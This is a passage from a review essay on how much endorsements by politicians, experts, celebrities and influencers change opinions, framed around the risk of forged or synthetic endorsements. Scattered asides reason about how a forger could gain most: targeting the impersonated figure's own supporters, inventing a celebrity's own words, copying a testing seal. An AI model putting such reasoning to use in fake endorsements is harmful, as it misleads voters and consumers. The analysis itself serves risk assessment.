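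The results do not rule out a small effect. All six estimates, for three questions and two groups of supporters, are shifts towards Biden, of between 0.01 and 0.06 standard deviations. The estimates are not independent, because they come from the same participants. On a yes-or-no question that divided people evenly, shifts of that size would equal about 1 to 3 percentage points. Zhang also ran the experiment nine months after the election and excluded the 8.8% who preferred another candidate. The remaining participants had already taken a side and were probably harder to persuade than undecided voters in October 2020.

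The endorsement had a much larger effect on opinions of *Nature*. Trump supporters' trust that the journal was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and their trust that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, 37.1% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s, and the endorsement reduced this by 14.2 percentage points. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. People seem to have learned mostly about the endorser, whereas surprising newspaper endorsements were more informative about the candidates than expected ones.

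Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed Zhang's data and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence for the smaller loss of trust in scientists generally that Zhang had estimated. New experiments support that wider effect. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (2026) reports three experiments with 6,281 participants in total. Journals' political statements in 2020 and 2024 reduced trust in science, mostly among moderates and conservatives. The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election* describes a similar experiment from 2020 with a tighter comparison, in which both groups read the same description of a journal but only one also read about its political position. Reading about the position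 again reduced trust in science.

An institution can weigh this harm to its reputation before it endorses a candidate, but a forger doesn't bear the harm. Someone who published a fake endorsement under a journal's name could damage the journal's reputation with half the country without changing any votes, and for some forgers that might be the purpose. These experiments do not measure how much of the damage would remain after the journal denied the endorsement.

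### Turnout and registration

An endorser can help a candidate by persuading people to switch from the opponent or by mobilising supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home. Persuading one voter to switch changes the margin by two votes, twice as much as mobilising one supporter. But mobilising may be easier, because the supporter does not have to change their mind. Before the 2024 election, the political scientist Mary-Kate Lizotte told PolitiFact that higher turnout among young women would help the Democrats, but that Taylor Swift was unlikely to change anyone's choice of candidate.

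Most of the evidence on Swift's fans is about clicks. After Swift endorsed Harris on 10 September 2024, 405,999 people followed her link to the government website Vote.gov within 24 hours, according to official figures in The Hillsdale Collegian's *Do pop stars impact polls?* (2024). Some had probably registered already, and others may have clicked without registering. Swift also posted about an hour after a televised debate between Harris and Trump, which may have prompted some people to look up how to vote. The link may matter as much as the celebrity. The New York Sun's *Celebrities Play a Crucial Role in Influencing Elections, Harvard Study Finds* quotes the study's author, Ashley Spillane, as concluding that celebrities have the most impact when they share practical information, such as a registration link or the date of the election.

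In August 2024, before the endorsement, the political scientists Allyson Shortle, Brooklyn Walker and Mark Harvey tested Swift's effect on turnout. They showed just over 1,000 people a picture of Swift with one of two appeals. About half were urged to vote, and the rest were urged to vote for Democrats. Their article in The Hill, *Study shows Taylor Swift's endorsement may turn off voters Harris needs*, reports that undecided fans rated their intention to vote at about 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 after seeing the nonpartisan appeal, compared with 0.40 after the partisan one. Fans who had already chosen a candidate did not respond noticeably to either.

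A drop of 0.31 is very large for one picture, and there are two reasons to doubt it. Every participant saw Swift, so the experiment cannot show whether the partisan appeal discouraged undecided fans or the nonpartisan one encouraged them. Also, few people are both undecided and fans. If one participant in ten was undecided and one in four was a fan, the result would rest on about 25 people, or a dozen per version. In groups that small, only a very large difference reaches statistical significance, so reported differences tend to overstate the true effect. A partisan appeal may well put off some fans who dislike politics, but this result is poor evidence of how large that effect is.

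Friedrich and Nitsch (2019), in *Celebrity Political Endorsement and Young Voters in Europe*, showed 971 students in five countries an advertisement for the European Union two weeks before the 2014 European elections. It featured either a famous singer (Bono or Robbie Williams) or an unknown young man, so the comparison isolates the effect of fame. Neither singer changed students' intention to vote in any country, but the average intention was already 4.27 out of 5, which left little room for an increase. In Spain, both singers made students less favourable to European integration, while in Germany Williams made them slightly more favourable.

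The most realistic test is *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* (Gerber, Green and Shaw, 2016), a registered trial in which Texas Republicans received a recorded phone message from their governor, Rick Perry, supporting a candidate for the state's Supreme Court. The calls changed neither turnout nor vote choice, according to J-PAL's summary of the trial. This is surprising because the endorser was a prominent member of the voters' own party, the office was obscure and the race was a primary, which should have favoured a large effect, as in the down-ballot contests in Georgia. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the surveys forced respondents to see the endorsement, whereas people at home can ignore the phone or hang up within seconds. They could do the same if a forger called them with a clone of the governor's voice.

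### Weak effects or small samples

A null result can mean that an endorsement has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. One way to distinguish these is to calculate the smallest effect the study would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 times the standard error for a test at the usual 5% threshold. The estimates below assume groups of equal size where the exact sizes are unknown.

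| Experiment | Effect it would detect 80% of the time |
| --- | --- |
| Jackson and colleagues, disagreement with the library policy | 10 percentage points |
| Grow Progress, each endorsement, with nine groups and one comparison group | 10 percentage points |
| Blatte and colleagues, all participants | 6 points on a 100-point scale |
| Blatte and colleagues, Republicans only | 10 points on a 100-point scale |
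| Friedrich and Nitsch, Britain only | 0.63 standard deviations |
| Zhang, views of the candidates among Trump supporters | 0.09 to 0.10 standard deviations |

Most of these experiments could miss an effect large enough to decide an election. The Winfrey study's disputed estimate amounts to about 3% of the primary vote. When opinion is evenly divided, an experiment needs about 4,400 people in each group to detect a 3-point effect reliably, and about 39,000 to detect a 1-point effect. The Grow Progress test's "no measurable effect" is therefore consistent with a gain or loss of several points. Dr. Phil's seven-point backlash is also near the limit of what the test could distinguish from noise, and with nine endorsements tested, one such result could easily arise by chance.

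Blatte and colleagues acknowledge the problem and put the statistical power of their overall estimate at 0.36, meaning a 36% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. But power calculated from the observed effect adds little to the p-value. The interval is more useful, and for Republicans it runs from a small loss to a gain of 12 points. The experiment gives good evidence that Trump's endorsement repels Democrats, but it does not establish that the endorsement fails to attract Republicans.

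Subgroup analyses do not solve the problem. Friedrich and Nitsch ran 40 analyses in each of three countries to see whether the singers were more persuasive to students who liked or trusted them, or who had little interest in politics. Five of the 120 results were significant, compared with about six expected by chance alone. Some of the five made little sense, such as the finding that Germans who thought Williams knew little about politics became more favourable to European integration.

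Zhang's experiment is the exception because it was large enough to rule out a big persuasive effect, at least for two famous politicians after an election. Repeated exposure doesn't seem to produce large changes either. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 US elections that used quizzes to encourage people to watch particular creators. By the end, creators who mostly discussed politics had shifted ratings of Harris's personal attributes by an estimated 0.04 on the study's index, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.17. This interval is compatible with no effect or with one large enough to matter in a close race.

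## In-group and expert endorsers: experiments on policy and health

Most people have less firm opinions about a particular tax rule or a new vaccine than about a presidential candidate, so an endorser may persuade them more easily. Experiments on policy and health also vary the type of endorser. An in-group endorser shares a party, religion or other identity with the audience, an out-group endorser belongs to a rival group, and an expert may be neither.

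### Party leaders and policy

Political scientists call a party leader's stated position on an issue a party cue. Republican leaders mostly take conservative positions and Democratic leaders liberal ones, so it is hard to tell whether people who follow a cue are loyal to the party or to its principles. Trump, however, had made both liberal and conservative statements on many issues. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) showed people real statements of both kinds. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to adopt his position, whether it was liberal or conservative.

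Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, repeated the experiment around the 2018 elections. They asked 978 people how much they cared about 20 issues. Several weeks later they asked the same people about a policy on each issue, and the survey randomly said that Trump took the liberal side, said that he took the conservative side, or didn't mention him. They scored opposition to the liberal position as −1, "don't know" as 0 and support as 1. The table shows how far each cue moved Republicans, with positive numbers for shifts in the liberal direction and 95% intervals in brackets.

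| How much the person cares about the issue | Trump takes the liberal side | Trump takes the conservative side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 0.32 (0.17 to 0.46) | −0.06 (−0.20 to 0.08) |
| Very much | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.31) | −0.18 (−0.27 to −0.10) |

A shift of 0.22 is equivalent to 11 in every 100 Republicans switching from opposing a liberal policy to supporting it. This is a large effect for one sentence, especially on issues people said they cared about. Barber and Pope conclude that caring about an issue reduces the effect of a cue against the party's usual position by about 30%. The evidence for this reduction is weaker than the evidence that the cue has an effect. The intervals in the first column overlap. Across the whole sample, only 3% of the ratings were "not at all", so the top row depends heavily on the straight line that Barber and Pope fitted through all five levels of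 importance. Barber and Pope also can't tell whether Republicans were following Trump personally or the party.

Few politicians have argued both sides of so many issues, so a forger would usually have to invent the surprising statements. The experiments suggest that loyal supporters would follow an invented position in either direction if they believed it was real. However, people with little political knowledge were among the most likely to follow, and according to Zaller's theory they are the least likely to come across the message outside a survey.

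Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found that arguments persuade partisans no less when their own party leader takes the other side (*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*). If the effects of arguments and cues simply add up, a good argument about the policy could offset a forged endorsement, even among people who never learn that the endorsement was forged.

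### Vaccine endorsements before and after the rollout

In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of experiments on health endorsements. Between 2020 and 2022 they ran 10 experiments on COVID-19 vaccines and masks with 85,191 American respondents, and two of these tested endorsements. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, they asked 14,946 adults how likely they would be to get a free, safe and effective vaccine with only a few mild side effects. For seven of the eight groups, the description included an endorsement from Trump, the government scientist Anthony Fauci, both of them, the respondent's physician, pharmacy or health insurer, or religious leaders. In March and April 2021 they repeated the test with 7,249 unvaccinated people and some new endorsers, including Joe Biden, Barack Obama and the basketball player LeBron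 James.

The table gives the change in the percentage of people who said they were likely to get the vaccine. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Endorser | Who was asked | Effect in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump, October 2020 | All adults | −9.2 | −14.3 to −4.1 |
| Fauci, October 2020 | All adults | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 |
| Biden, spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −9.7 | −16.8 to −2.6 |
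| Obama, spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −10.9 | −17.8 to −4.0 |

Trump's endorsement made Democrats less willing to get the vaccine and strong Republicans more willing, and average willingness fell. Fauci's endorsement had a similar effect in both parties. When respondents read that both men had endorsed the vaccine, the average decline and the gap between the parties disappeared.

Fauci's endorsement was the only one of the 15 tested across the two experiments that worked as intended for everyone. It is also the least certain result in the table, because one of 15 tests could produce a false positive and Baxter-King and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. The first experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 7 points or more, so a physician's endorsement could have helped by several points without the effect reaching significance.

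The apparent collapse in the power of endorsements in spring 2021 may reflect a change in who was surveyed. In October 2020 everybody was unvaccinated. By the following spring nearly half of adults had received a dose, and the second experiment excluded them. Suppose that Fauci's endorsement raises vaccination intentions by 12 points in the keener half of the population and lowers them by 1 point in the other half, for an average increase of 5.5 points. Once the keener half has been vaccinated, a survey of everyone else would show an effect of −1 point, even if nobody had changed their opinion of Fauci. The actual estimate for Fauci in 2021 was negative and not statistically significant. Trump had also begun attacking Fauci by then, and the effect of those attacks can't be separated from the effect of the change in sample with these data.

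Baxter-King and colleagues tried to make the surveys comparable by predicting which respondents would still be unvaccinated in late 2022 and analysing only those respondents. The patterns were similar, but the groups were small and the estimates imprecise.

The reaction to Biden and Obama is harder to explain, because unvaccinated Democrats also responded negatively, even though they shared a party with both men. Baxter-King and colleagues suggest that these Democrats had weak ties to their party, or took any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. Another possible reason is that 79% of them already said they were likely to get vaccinated, so that share had more room to fall than to rise. The estimates also don't measure how Biden's endorsement affected people who had already been vaccinated, some of whom may have done so partly because of it.

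### Why information moved both parties

In the other eight experiments, Baxter-King and colleagues tested official guidance, vaccine requirements and facts. In the most successful one, they told vaccinated people that doctors expected another winter surge and that boosters were the best protection against severe disease. This raised the share intending to get a booster from 56% to 64%, and the share intending to get one for their children from 60% to 76%. Republicans started lower than Democrats, but both moved by similar amounts, which the researchers call persuasion "in parallel".

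A likely explanation is that a warning about a winter surge gives everybody the same reason to get a booster, whereas Trump's name gives many Republicans a reason to accept the vaccine and many Democrats a reason to doubt it. The evidence that information moves both parties in parallel is imprecise, though. For adult boosters, the estimated difference in effect between the strongest Democrats and the strongest Republicans was zero, but the margin of error was about 7 points either way, nearly as large as the effect itself. The information also failed in about half the tests. Telling unvaccinated people in September 2021 that the Delta variant was twice as contagious as the original virus changed almost nothing. People in the booster experiment were easier to persuade because they had all already accepted a vaccine.

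The information also included endorsers. The booster message cited doctors, researchers and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The mask experiments, which Baxter-King and colleagues classify as guidance, isolate an expert endorser's effect quite well. The June 2021 experiment gave 30,857 people three possible rules for wearing masks indoors. Half saw the words "Following CDC recommendations" before the rule that only unvaccinated people needed masks. The words raised support for that rule from about 24% to 30%, with no sign of a difference between the parties. By September the CDC had switched to recommending masks for everyone, and the same words raised support for that rule by only 1.5 points, from 68%. An expert institution can therefore move both parties in the same direction, at least on a question where people expect it to set the rules.

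### Trump's endorsement in a field trial

By October 2021, 91% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans had been vaccinated. The Democrats whom Trump's endorsement had put off a year earlier had mostly been vaccinated, and a large share of the people who still hadn't were Trump supporters. Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, surveyed unvaccinated Republicans in August and September 2021. They found that 40% had a great deal of confidence in Trump's vaccine advice, compared with 23% in their own doctor's and 11% in Fauci's.

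Larsen and colleagues then tested whether Trump's endorsement changed behaviour. They made a 27-second advertisement from real news clips in which Trump recommended the vaccine on Fox News. They randomly selected 1,014 counties where less than half the population had been vaccinated and paid YouTube to show the advertisement there. It ran 11.6 million times and reached about 6 million people. Viewers could skip it after five seconds, so it opened with a line about Trump urging all Americans to get vaccinated. The outcome was the number of first doses the CDC recorded in each county.

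The average treated county recorded an estimated 103 additional vaccinations, or 104,036 across all treated counties. The advertising cost $96,409, about 93 cents per additional vaccination. Survey experiments cannot provide a cost per vaccination, but this one rests on a very uncertain estimate, with a 95% interval from 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more. Larsen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.097 from a one-tailed test, which tests only whether the advertisement helped. The usual two-tailed value would be 0.19. At the lower end of their 90% interval, each additional vaccination cost about $59. When larger counties are given more weight, the estimated effect shrinks and is no longer even marginally significant.

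The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. If it is right, the advertisement led about one viewer in 58 to get vaccinated, even though some viewers had already had a dose and only 12% of showings ran to the end. Larsen and colleagues note that advertisements usually have tiny effects on behaviour. The true effect was probably smaller than 103 extra vaccinations per county, but the campaign was so cheap that even a tenth of that could have made it worthwhile.

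The advertisement seemed to work better in counties where Trump's share of the 2016 vote was below 69%, the median for the sample. Larsen and colleagues suggest that viewers in the most conservative places faced more pressure from neighbours who opposed the vaccine. Crowds of loyal supporters had booed Trump that autumn for recommending it. A leader's supporters may therefore reject an endorsement that conflicts with what their group believes. The trial did not test a version of the advertisement without Trump, so it cannot separate the effect of the endorser from that of the message. Larsen and colleagues accept that another good advertisement might have worked as well.

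Smaller studies of the same endorsement disagree. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, showed unvaccinated Trump voters a video of either Trump or a public health expert. Those who watched Trump were 85% more likely than the comparison group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. But with only 387 participants, about 130 per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 16 points or more. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* describes an April 2021 trial with unvaccinated people that found only mixed evidence that Trump persuaded conservatives. It notes that earlier studies with better results had asked about a hypothetical vaccine in the summer of 2020, before opinions had hardened and willing people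 had been vaccinated.

### Celebrities, doctors and health agencies

Vaccination divided Americans by party, but in many places health advice is not partisan. *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2024) reports a Twitter experiment to promote immunisation in Indonesia. Forty-six celebrities and organisations, with 7.8 million followers in total, let the researchers post from their accounts at random. In some posts the celebrity appeared to have written the message, and in others the celebrity retweeted someone else's. When a follower shared a message, the follower's own contacts saw who had written it but not necessarily which celebrity had relayed it. This let the researchers separate the effect of a celebrity's endorsement from the effect of the celebrity's audience size.

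Users were 72% more likely to share or like a message with a celebrity's name on it than a similar message without one. About two-thirds of this increase came from the celebrity appearing as the author, and the rest from the celebrity passing the message on. A forger would therefore probably have more influence by inventing a celebrity's own words than by making the celebrity appear to share somebody else's. Citing a medical source reduced retweets by 27%, perhaps because it made the message sound less like the celebrity.

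People can share a message without believing it. In phone surveys, Alatas and colleagues found that people randomly exposed to the campaign held fewer false beliefs about vaccination and reported more vaccinations among their friends. This comparison measures the effect of the whole campaign and does not isolate the celebrities' contribution.

Aunger, Coville and colleagues (2024), in *Experimenting to increase the effectiveness of a national campaign on hygiene behavior*, compared different kinds of endorser by text message in Tanzania. Everyone in the two handwashing experiments read "Washing hands regularly saves lives", either unattributed or attributed to a national football player, a doctor known from the media or the Ministry of Health. The researchers then asked how much of 20 litres of water people would set aside for handwashing. In a separate experiment, they told some people that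 a well-known model supported improved toilets through her charity, and asked about spending on toilets. The intervals are calculated from the published p-values.

| Endorser | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Football player | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.21 |
| Doctor | 0.01 | −0.12 to 0.13 |
| Ministry of Health | 0.02 | −0.12 to 0.16 |
| Model | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.30 |

In the first survey, the football player's name added nearly a litre to an average of about 8 litres. The player appeared to do better than the doctor, but the intervals overlap so much that there may be no real difference. If there is one, fame doesn't explain it, since the doctor had more than twice as many Instagram followers, and neither does approval, since participants rated the two almost equally. Aunger and colleagues suggest that the player's public image fitted the campaign better. The model's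 result is not directly comparable because the comparison group in that experiment read no message about toilets, so the 0.17 includes the effect of raising the subject.

Aunger and colleagues also tested a story about a fictional mother, Devota, whose baby died after an infection caused by poor sanitation. Across all versions of the story, the effect was 0.11 standard deviations, about the same as the average for the endorsements, so a forger with a suitable story may not need to use a famous person's name.

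Health advice often comes from several institutions at once. *Assessing WHO's influence* (Matsumura, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2020 experiment that asked 3,307 people in Canada, Japan and the United States when they would take various hypothetical vaccines. Each vaccine had a random set of properties and a random combination of endorsements from the World Health Organization (WHO), the CDC, Oxford University and the Gates Foundation. Nearly every endorsement made people willing to take the vaccine sooner. The WHO's endorsement had the largest effect in Canada but the smallest in Japan and the United States, where the CDC's had the largest.

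The WHO's endorsement also had less effect when other institutions endorsed the vaccine too. In Canada, its coefficient was −0.59 on the model's scale when the WHO was the only endorser, with negative numbers meaning earlier vaccination. Each additional endorser weakened this by 0.20, so the WHO's endorsement added nothing once the other three had endorsed it. The American estimates follow the same pattern, but less clearly. People apparently learn most of what they want to know from the first expert endorsement. If so, a forged endorsement would be most persuasive for a product or treatment that no real expert has endorsed, where readers would also have the fewest genuine statements to check it against.

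### Backlash against authorities

Endorsements from experts and religious leaders can also backfire. Karpa, Pisareva and colleagues (2026), in *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent*, surveyed 1,420 parents in Kazakhstan in March 2025 about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Some parents read that the country's president, its Grand Mufti (the highest Sunni Muslim authority) or its Chief Sanitary Doctor had endorsed the vaccine and declared it safe. Among parents who read no endorsement, 76% said they planned to vaccinate their children or already had. Each of the three endorsements lowered this share by 6 to 7 percentage points.

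Nearly all of the fall came from non-Muslims, whose intentions dropped by 11 to 12 points whoever the endorser was. Among ethnic Russians, who made up most of the non-Muslims, intentions dropped by 15 to 19 points. Karpa and colleagues attribute the backlash to low trust in the state and resentment of compulsory vaccination during the pandemic. This would explain why even the doctor's endorsement lowered intentions, since all three endorsers represented authority.

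The paper's own figures, however, suggest that the backlash occurred almost entirely among parents whose children had already been vaccinated, and who could no longer decide otherwise. Among the 529 parents whose children were still unvaccinated, the endorsements had almost no effect. In the comparison group, 39% of these parents planned to vaccinate, while 76% of all parents answered "yes", so about 98% of those with vaccinated children must have answered "yes". The endorsements must have reduced that to roughly 88%. Some of these parents may have answered "no" to show their annoyance with the government, which would be a real reaction to the endorser but would not leave any more children unvaccinated. Across the whole sample of 3,124 people, including those without children, the endorsements had no detectable effect.

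*Despite misinformation, low trust, and conflict in Somalia, high demand for vaccines* (Aarslew, Haas and Khadka, 2023) reports an experiment from August 2021 that asked Somalis whether everyone should be vaccinated against COVID-19. Agreement fell from 95% to 85% when the question attributed this view to the militant group Al-Shabaab. It also fell by 8 points when the question attributed the view to clan elders and religious leaders, whom respondents said they trusted. Attributing it to government health authorities increased support. The result for elders and religious leaders is fragile, because it is not significant on the full four-point scale of agreement. With 95% already in favour, any endorsement could also lower support much more easily than raise it. Still, endorsements from these trusted local leaders did not increase support, as many health organisations expect them to.

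### When a shared identity helps

An endorser who shares a group with the audience seems to be more persuasive when that group is relevant to the question. A Republican who is unsure about a policy can learn something from a Republican president's position. A Muslim parent in Kazakhstan learns little from hearing that a vaccine is halal unless the parent had worried that it might not be. When Karpa and colleagues asked people to describe their experience of vaccination, only two of the 829 who answered gave religion as a reason for opposing it. Most doubters worried about side effects or whether vaccines worked. The Grand Mufti's endorsement did not persuade Muslim parents, though they did not react against it.

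Trump's endorsement in October 2020 appealed to strong Republicans but reduced total support, because Democrats also read it and reacted against it. Officials who speak in public cannot easily avoid this backlash, but a forger could avoid much of it by sending a fake only to the endorser's own side. A forged expert endorsement would need less targeting on a subject where both parties still accept the expert's advice, as they did with the CDC's rule on masks.

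People may trust an in-group endorser more without agreeing with them much more. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which few people have firm views about. Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party 1.03 points more, on a scale from 0 to 10, than one from the other party, but their support for the technology was only 0.37 points higher. For Democrats, the differences were 1.26 and 0.41 points. Because both comparisons are with a messenger from the rival party, part of the small gain in support may be backlash against that party.

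## Laboratory experiments on celebrity endorsement in consumer choice

Endorsers should be able to sway consumer choices easily, because choosing a shampoo is less risky than accepting a vaccine and rarely divides people by party. Advertising researchers have tested celebrity endorsements in the laboratory since the 1970s, usually by showing people a print advertisement with or without a celebrity and asking what they think of the product. Some researchers invented both the product and the endorsement, as others did with political candidates.

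Knoll and Matthes (2017) pooled this research in a meta-analysis of 46 studies published up to April 2016, with 10,357 participants and 367 measured effects. They included only experiments that compared a real celebrity with no endorser or with a different kind of endorser. The average effect was *d* = 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.17, so celebrities made no detectable difference overall.

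This average is not very useful because it mixes experiments that compared a celebrity with no endorser and those that compared a celebrity with another endorser. The table separates the two types and shows results for people's attitudes to the product.

| Celebrity compared with | Effect on attitudes (*d*) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No endorsement | 0.24 | 0.04 to 0.43 |
| Unknown model or athlete | −0.32 | −0.73 to 0.08 |
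| Quality seal or award | −0.44 | −0.81 to −0.07 |
| Government employee | −0.45 | −1.01 to 0.12 |
| Another brand that vouches for the product | −0.58 | −1.16 to 0.01 |

The top row shows the endorser effect. A *d* of 0.24 means that if you randomly picked one person who saw the celebrity and one who didn't, the first would rate the product higher about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the celebrity made no difference. On average, celebrities had no significant effect on whether people remembered the product, liked the advertisement or intended to buy.

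The comparison with an unknown model or athlete comes closest to isolating the effect of fame, and it shows no benefit, although the interval allows for a small one. Seals and awards worked better than celebrities, perhaps because they suggest that somebody has tested the product. But Knoll and Matthes cite only one paper each for the comparisons with seals and with other brands, and the government employee appeared in a single study about a political issue. If the result for seals is right, a forger might gain more by copying a testing body's seal than a film star's face, and would not need AI to copy the seal.

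### Why the effects range from 0.90 to −0.96

Sampling noise explains only about 37% of the variation among the 367 effects. The rest reflects real differences, mostly between studies. Knoll and Matthes looked for the causes of these differences with a meta-regression, which predicts the effect in each experiment from features such as the celebrity's sex and profession, how well the celebrity fits the product, and whether people already know the product.

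The highest prediction is 0.90, for a male actor who fits an unfamiliar product and endorses it only implicitly, by appearing with it or using it. The lowest is −0.96, for a female model who explicitly recommends a product she doesn't fit. The table shows some predictions for actors, compared with no endorsement. The figure of −0.12 is calculated from the other three, since the statistical model adds the effects of the features.

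| Endorser of an unfamiliar product | Good fit, implicit support | Poor fit, explicit support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Male actor | 0.90 | −0.12 |
| Female actor | 0.44 | −0.58 |

The average of these four cases is 0.16, which describes none of them well. Comparisons with seals and other endorsers lower the overall average further, to nearly zero.

The fit between endorser and product made a medium-sized difference. A model suits cosmetics, for example, but an athlete doesn't suit a guitar. The effect of fit is easier to explain if people treat endorsers as sources of information, since an athlete has relevant experience with running shoes but not with guitars. Under balance theory, the athlete's fans should warm to both products equally. Fit affected what people thought of the product and whether they intended to buy it, but had no detectable effect on how much they liked the advertisement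 itself.

Celebrity endorsements also helped unfamiliar products slightly more than familiar ones, as all the main theories of endorsement predict. Repeating the endorsement made no difference, but participants in the experiments in that analysis saw it at most five times.

More surprisingly, implicit support did considerably better than open recommendations, which Knoll and Matthes had expected to work better because they signal commitment. They suggest that a recommendation reminds people that somebody is trying to sell them something, so people start to argue back. Advertising researchers call people's understanding of such motives and tactics persuasion knowledge. If this explanation is right, a fake photograph of an actor wearing a watch could be more persuasive than a fake video of the actor praising it.

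### What a regression on so few studies can establish

The prediction of 0.90 assumes that the effects of fit, sex, profession and implicit support add up, and is not the average result of any group of experiments. There are too few studies to test this assumption. Judging from the published statistics, about 30 studies measured attitudes to the product, 17 measured intentions and 10 measured attitudes to the advertisement. A common rule of thumb is to have ten studies for each feature in a regression, but the full model for attitudes to the product estimates ten coefficients. The model for attitudes to the advertisement estimates up to eight from about ten studies. Knoll and Matthes report that this model explained 100% of the real variation, but with so few studies a model can fit almost perfectly by chance.

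The other problem is that nobody randomly assigned these features across experiments, which more studies would not fix. According to Knoll and Matthes, no experiment had directly compared implicit with explicit endorsements. The "implicit" group includes conditioning experiments, in which researchers just show a face and a brand together, so the apparent benefit of implicit endorsement may come from the laboratory procedure. When researchers used a real advertisement, Knoll and Matthes assumed that the celebrity fitted the product, because advertisers choose their endorsers carefully. Part of the apparent benefit of fit may therefore come from using a professionally made advertisement.

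The regression shows that the effects vary far more than chance would produce, and it suggests which features to test next. Fit has the best support because individual experiments have also varied it directly. The advantage of men over women has much less support, since Knoll and Matthes knew of only one experiment that had compared them, and that experiment did not report enough statistics for them to include it.

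### Social media influencers

Influencers are people who became known by posting on social media, and their followers may feel closer to them than to a film star. Pan, Blut and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer marketing effectiveness*, combined 1,531 effect sizes from 251 papers. Followers' social identity, meaning their sense of belonging to the influencer's community, correlated most strongly with their attitudes to what the influencer promoted (correlation 0.53, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.60).

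A correlation of 0.53 is equivalent to a *d* of about 1.25, five times the effect of adding a celebrity in Knoll and Matthes's analysis. But a post from a beloved influencer would not necessarily change attitudes by that much. People may follow an influencer because they already like the same brands, and someone who answers one question enthusiastically may answer the next the same way. Pan and colleagues also corrected the correlations for measurement error, which makes them larger.

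The same analysis found that followers who identified with an influencer had less persuasion knowledge, while those who knew more about the products had more. If identification does make people less wary, a forger would do best to target the impersonated influencer's own followers. But these followers also know how the influencer normally talks and would be the first to hear a denial.

Influencers' power looks more modest in experiments. A 2024 meta-analysis by Lee and colleagues found that influencers were slightly more persuasive than a brand's own advertising (*d* = 0.16, interval 0.05 to 0.27). Their advantage over celebrities was only 0.07 (interval −0.16 to 0.30), and results varied widely across the 23 experiments behind that estimate. Influencers with more than a million followers beat celebrities by 0.33, whereas "nano-influencers", with fewer than 10,000, did worse than celebrities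 by 0.46. The result for nano-influencers comes from four experiments, three of them from the same paper. Participants in such experiments may also never have heard of a minor influencer, so the results are weak evidence of how that person's real followers would react.

In *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers*, Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain (2025) analysed 71 papers and 135 experiments and concluded instead that influencers are more effective than celebrities, brand posts and virtual influencers. They also found that small and medium-sized influencers were better at getting people to like, share or comment, while large ones had more effect on intentions to buy.

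The average effects are still small. According to the web appendix of *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers*, influencers raised purchase intention by the equivalent of a *d* of about 0.24, excluding comparisons with virtual influencers. The effect on brand attitudes was about 0.14 and not statistically significant. These averages have the same weakness as Knoll and Matthes's overall figure, because they combine comparisons with celebrities, brand posts and no endorsement.

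### Openly artificial endorsers

A virtual influencer is an invented character, usually computer-generated, with its own social media account. Its posts are not synthetic endorsements, because it doesn't use a real person's name. But they are a useful comparison because they show how well an artificial endorser performs when the audience can know it is artificial.

Moji Barari and colleagues found that human influencers were more effective than virtual ones on average, but their appendix lists experiments in which humans did better, worse or about the same. The appendix also seems to classify pets as virtual influencers, since that category includes five experiments from a paper on pet influencers. Those experiments are poor evidence of how people would respond to an AI-made person.

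Fanjue Liu and Leping You ran a cleaner test, described in *Look Who's Talking* from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications. In four studies, participants read news articles that showed an influencer's Instagram posts about climate change. All the influencers were virtual or fictional, but the researchers told some participants that the influencer was human and others that it was powered by AI. Participants thought the supposed humans were more self-interested but also more authentic. Passing off an artificial endorser as human therefore seems to make it look more authentic, although authenticity ratings don't show how many people changed their minds about the climate.

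A virtual influencer could also serve as a baseline, like the unknown resident in the bridge-bond example. A seller can legally invent a pleasant character to promote a product, so the added effect of a stolen identity is only how much more it persuades people than an invented character would.

### Intentions to buy and actual purchases

Most of these experiments measure stated purchase intentions rather than actual purchases. *How the type of sports-related endorser influences consumers' purchase intentions* explains that researchers accept stated intention as a substitute because real purchases are hard to measure. Many of them rely on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts that people will act on their intentions if they are free to do so and face no social pressure against it. But participants who say they would probably buy a watch are rarely asked to spend any money.

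Pan and colleagues report separate correlations for intentions, purchases and sales. The brackets in the table give the 95% interval and the number of samples.

| Characteristic | Intention to buy | Purchases | Sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
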